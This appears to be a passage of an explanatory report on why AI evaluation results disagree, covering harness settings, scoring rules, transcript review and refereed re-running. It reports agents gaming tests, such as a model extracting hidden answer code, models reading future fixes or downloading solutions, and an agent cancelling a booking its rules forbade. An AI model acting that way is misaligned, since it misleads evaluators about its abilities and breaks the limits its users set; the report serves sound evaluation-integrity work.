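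The table probably also explains a smaller discrepancy. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's score as 98.6%, while the live announcement gave 99.9%. Those are the Provider Adapter scores at maximum and high effort, respectively. Reporting the best of the six settings is a mild case of publishing the best of many runs, and here it gives a score 1.6 points above the average.

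A tight budget for each task can also make one harness look worse than another. *Benchmarks as Software* found that moving OpenAI models from the company's Codex harness to Terminus 2 cut their Terminal-Bench scores by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, so the models had been running out of time. An investigator who finds that two harnesses differ should try a longer time limit before concluding that one of them is worse.

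### The same scoring rule

Evaluators can reach opposite verdicts on the same run. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) scored 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations in several ways. The benchmark's scoring compares the final state of the database with the correct one, while an AI judge reads the conversation and decides whether the agent succeeded. The judge gave the same verdict on 98.2% of conversations when it judged them twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%.

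In one conversation, a customer asked an airline's agent to cancel a booking. The rules did not allow the agent to cancel it, but it did so anyway and ended the conversation politely. The benchmark failed the run and the judge passed it. The judge was consistent, but it was measuring something different from the benchmark.

SWE-bench Verified counts a solution as correct if the repaired software passes automated tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the software's maintainers reviewed solutions from five models and would have rejected about half of those that passed. So a developer who reports that 80% of solutions pass the tests and an outsider who reports that 40% are good enough to use can both be right.

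The quickest way to settle such a dispute is to score one set of saved answers with both evaluations' scoring rules. If the gap still appears, the difference in rules is causing it, and nobody needs to run the model again.

### The same treatment of cheating

Agents sometimes find answers they were not supposed to see or trick the scoring software. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its usual harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

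| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

Every row uses the same model, tasks and runs, yet the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Ignoring the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, so the upper limit of that estimate's interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, though METR considers none of the three estimates robust. If a developer published 270 hours and an outside evaluator published 11, both could have reported their data accurately.

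The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 shows a different effect of cheating. Its developer, IQuestLab, first reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, ahead of much larger models. According to The Decoder, an outside developer known as Xeophon then noticed that the test environment contained the software's complete version history, including the later fixes, and the model had been reading these solutions. AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* attributes the fault to outdated copies of the environment and reports that IQuestLab lowered the score to 76.2% after repeating the test in the official environment. Epoch avoids this problem by deleting the later history and blocking network access.

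The correction amounts to 26 of the 500 tasks, but some of the drop in score may be due to chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on this benchmark and found that scores from single runs had a standard deviation above 1.5 points, even at temperature 0. If IQuestLab's two scores each came from one run with that much noise, the true effect of closing the loophole could be from about 1 to 9 points. Counting the successful runs in which the model had copied a fix would give a firmer upper limit on the effect, though the model might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

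### What transcripts add to a score

A transcript is the full record of an agent's run, including its instructions, messages, commands and the output of those commands. An investigator can use transcripts to work out how much of a gap between evaluation results a particular fault explains.

CAISI, the US government institute, searched its old transcripts for cheating and described the method in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Several AI models read each transcript alongside a list of known tricks and the intended solution, and rated from 1 to 10 how confident they were in any cheating they found. CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people checked every successful one.

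Successful cheating was rare on most tests. Hamin and Edelman, who summarise the results for CAISI, report it in at least 0.3% of runs on both Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and SWE-bench Verified. The rate was at least 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit a specific software flaw. Some agents crashed the server by flooding it with data instead of exploiting the flaw.

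These records can show that a worrying difference between evaluations had little effect on the scores. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators had run it without. The benchmark's documentation stated no clear preference, and CAISI discovered the difference only by reading transcripts that others had posted. Internet access would let an agent look up the real fix, but CAISI found only one model, o3, that had used a newer version of the code to solve a task, which it did in two of 498 tasks. That added at most 0.4 points to o3's score, a limit readers could not have worked out from the scores alone.

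Transcripts also reveal scores that are too low. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite a scoring bug that made METR underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one set of tasks. They also studied an airline customer service test that measures how often an agent succeeds at a task in all five attempts. Faulty and ambiguous tasks had made the test understate this rate by nearly 50%.

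AI judges that review transcripts make mistakes too. Human annotators in Im's study confirmed 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change. The AI judge passed at least 10 of them, even though it had the full transcript. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had occurred. Evaluators should use fixed rules wherever a rule can define the fault, and treat an AI judge's count of faults as a minimum.

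Transcripts may reveal secret test questions, so evaluators can't always publish them. CAISI suggests releasing a representative sample, or at least the settings and the method of review.

### Why one honest party can be enough

When honest results are exact, a vote needs 2f + 1 results to identify up to f false ones. Settling a dispute over a repeatable computation takes only f + 1 results. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) showed that a client with little computing power can get the right answer from several servers as long as one of them is honest.

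The method works because two parties who start with the same inputs and reach different results must have diverged at some step. Suppose a developer and an outsider apply the same fixed scoring rule to the same 1,000 saved answers, and the developer counts 900 refusals while the outsider counts 800.

1. Each party commits to its running total after every answer, so that it can't change its figures later.
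2. A referee asks both for their totals after answer 500. If the totals match, the parties diverged in the second half. If they differ, the parties diverged in the first half.
3. The referee keeps halving the range. Ten comparisons are enough to find a single answer before which the totals match and after which they don't.
4. The referee scores that one answer. Whoever scored it differently has reported a false result.

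An honest party never loses such a dispute, because the referee's result always matches its own. Four dishonest evaluators who all report 900 would outvote one honest evaluator, but a referee would rule for the honest one. Identifying four false results therefore takes five evaluators, instead of the nine needed for a majority vote. A computation of a million steps would need only about 20 comparisons, so the referee's work barely grows with the size of the computation.

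*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to neural networks. The referee first finds the step of training or inference (running a trained model) where the parties diverged, then the single operation within it, such as a matrix multiplication. Repeating that operation takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. The whole procedure takes less than ten times as much computation as running the model once, whereas a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much.

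If every party is dishonest, the referee will accept a false result. The method also can't detect an error that the parties share. If both use the same faulty answer key, they will get the same wrong total and have nothing to dispute. If they used different models or harnesses, their evaluations differed from the start, which is another reason to begin with the list of checks.

### Which evaluations are repeatable

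Scoring saved answers by a fixed rule gives the same result every time, but rerunning the model usually doesn't, even at temperature 0. This is because computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes work by Thinking Machines Lab that traced much of this variation to batch size, the number of requests a server handles together, which changes the order of the additions. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) identifies another source in the inference engine, the software that runs the model.

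For models with public weights, the remaining variation is small. In *DiFR* (2025), a verifier repeated a provider's work with the same weights and random seed, and more than 98% of tokens matched. This was enough to detect almost perfectly, within 300 tokens, whether a provider had secretly compressed the model. But a referee who needs honest parties to agree exactly would need a higher match rate. If each token matched 98% of the time independently, a 300-token answer would match in full only 0.2% of the time.

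Special software can remove the variation. Arun and colleagues fix the order of the additions, which makes a small Llama model about 60% slower. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results from a model's linear layers, where most of the arithmetic happens, on three generations of graphics chips. Refereed re-running is therefore practical for downloadable models if the parties agree on the software beforehand.

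Outsiders can't re-run a closed model because they don't have its weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes attaching a proof to each answer, like those described earlier but also covering hidden prompts and the rule for choosing each token. Until developers adopt something similar, an outsider can only send the same request again and compare the answers statistically.

Agent evaluations are the hardest to repeat, because one different word early in a run can lead to different actions, and live websites change between runs. A referee can still re-score a saved transcript, so disputes about scoring are much easier to settle than disputes about what the model would do on another attempt.

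### Another evaluation or a closer look

Suppose two scores conflict and an investigator thinks there is a 45% chance that the settings differ, a 30% chance that scoring or cheating is responsible, a 15% chance that the gap is luck, and a 10% chance that someone reported a false result. Suppose also that each check finds its cause if that cause is present. A new evaluation costs $20,000, roughly what ARC Prize spent on a run of Astra with the cheaper harness. The other numbers are invented.

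| Check | Cost | Chance of finding the cause | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the settings | $200 | 45% | $4 |
| Review the transcripts | $2,000 | 30% | $67 |
| Run a new evaluation | $20,000 | 15% | $1,333 |

Working down the table and stopping when the cause appears costs $6,300 on average, while starting with the new evaluation and working up costs about $21,800. The general rule is to begin with the check with the lowest cost per percentage point. Kirgis and colleagues likewise argue that analysing transcripts is far cheaper than running more evaluations, although the advantage shrinks if people must read thousands of long transcripts by hand.

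A new evaluation is the better choice when the existing records agree on all five checks, when someone refuses to share them, or when the gap is small enough to be due to chance. Smaller gaps take more runs to resolve. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation for SWE-bench Verified in which detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine runs and a 1-point difference about 36. By the same arithmetic, a 5-point difference takes two.

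The new evaluator should copy the developer's set-up exactly. If it gets the developer's score, the difference in set-ups explains the disagreement. If it gets the outsider's score, the developer has to explain why its set-up doesn't reproduce its result. An evaluator that uses a third set-up may get a third score, which would make the disagreement harder to explain.

### From inconsistent to deliberate

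An investigator can call two results inconsistent only if they are for the same property, were obtained under the same conditions, and differ by more than honest error could explain. Astra's 99.9% and 62.7% don't meet this standard because the conditions differed.

A claim that a particular result is wrong requires evidence about how that result was produced. Disagreement with most other evaluations is weak evidence if those evaluations may share a flaw. A transcript in which the model copies the answer, a scoring bug that others can reproduce, or a referee's re-run is much stronger. For IQuest-Coder, the version history in the test environment showed what was wrong with the original score, and the developer's correction confirmed it.

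None of this shows that anyone meant to deceive. That takes evidence of what people knew and did, such as internal messages, a warning they ignored or an attempt to hide something. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* describes several cases that a bare score could not have told apart:

- OpenBlock, which makes an agent called OB-1, lengthened or otherwise changed the time limits in one submission. It said it hadn't known this was against the rules, and soon resubmitted.
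- OpenBlock also stored encrypted solutions inside the agent's program. It later apologised publicly.
- QuantFlow uploaded each task's test files with its agent and called this an accident of how it had adapted its code.
- ForgeCode's agent downloaded solutions from the internet in several runs. Terminal-Bench changed the scores for those runs to zero.

The encrypted solutions are the best evidence of intent, because encryption hides them from anyone who inspects the program and an innocent reason for including them is hard to imagine. Changed time limits and stray test files could easily be mistakes. In ForgeCode's case, the agent may have found the solutions without anyone at the company planning it. Terminal-Bench distinguishes a model exploiting a loophole from cheating by the people who submit it. Its definition of cheating doesn't require intent, so it can remove a submission without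 deciding whether the submitters' excuse is true.

Errors that always favour the developer are weaker evidence of dishonesty than they seem. Developers tend to look for bugs when a score is disappointing and to publish when it is good, so the honest mistakes that survive will mostly raise the score. Six in a row that raise it are therefore more likely than the 1.6% chance expected if honest mistakes were equally likely to raise or lower a score. The same caution applies to corrections. Live Science reports that OpenAI changed Astra's published hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, from 4.2% to 2.0% after launch and then changed it back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed the shifting figures to repeated testing under slightly different conditions in search of the best score. A clerical error would look the same from outside, and only the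 records of those tests could distinguish the two.
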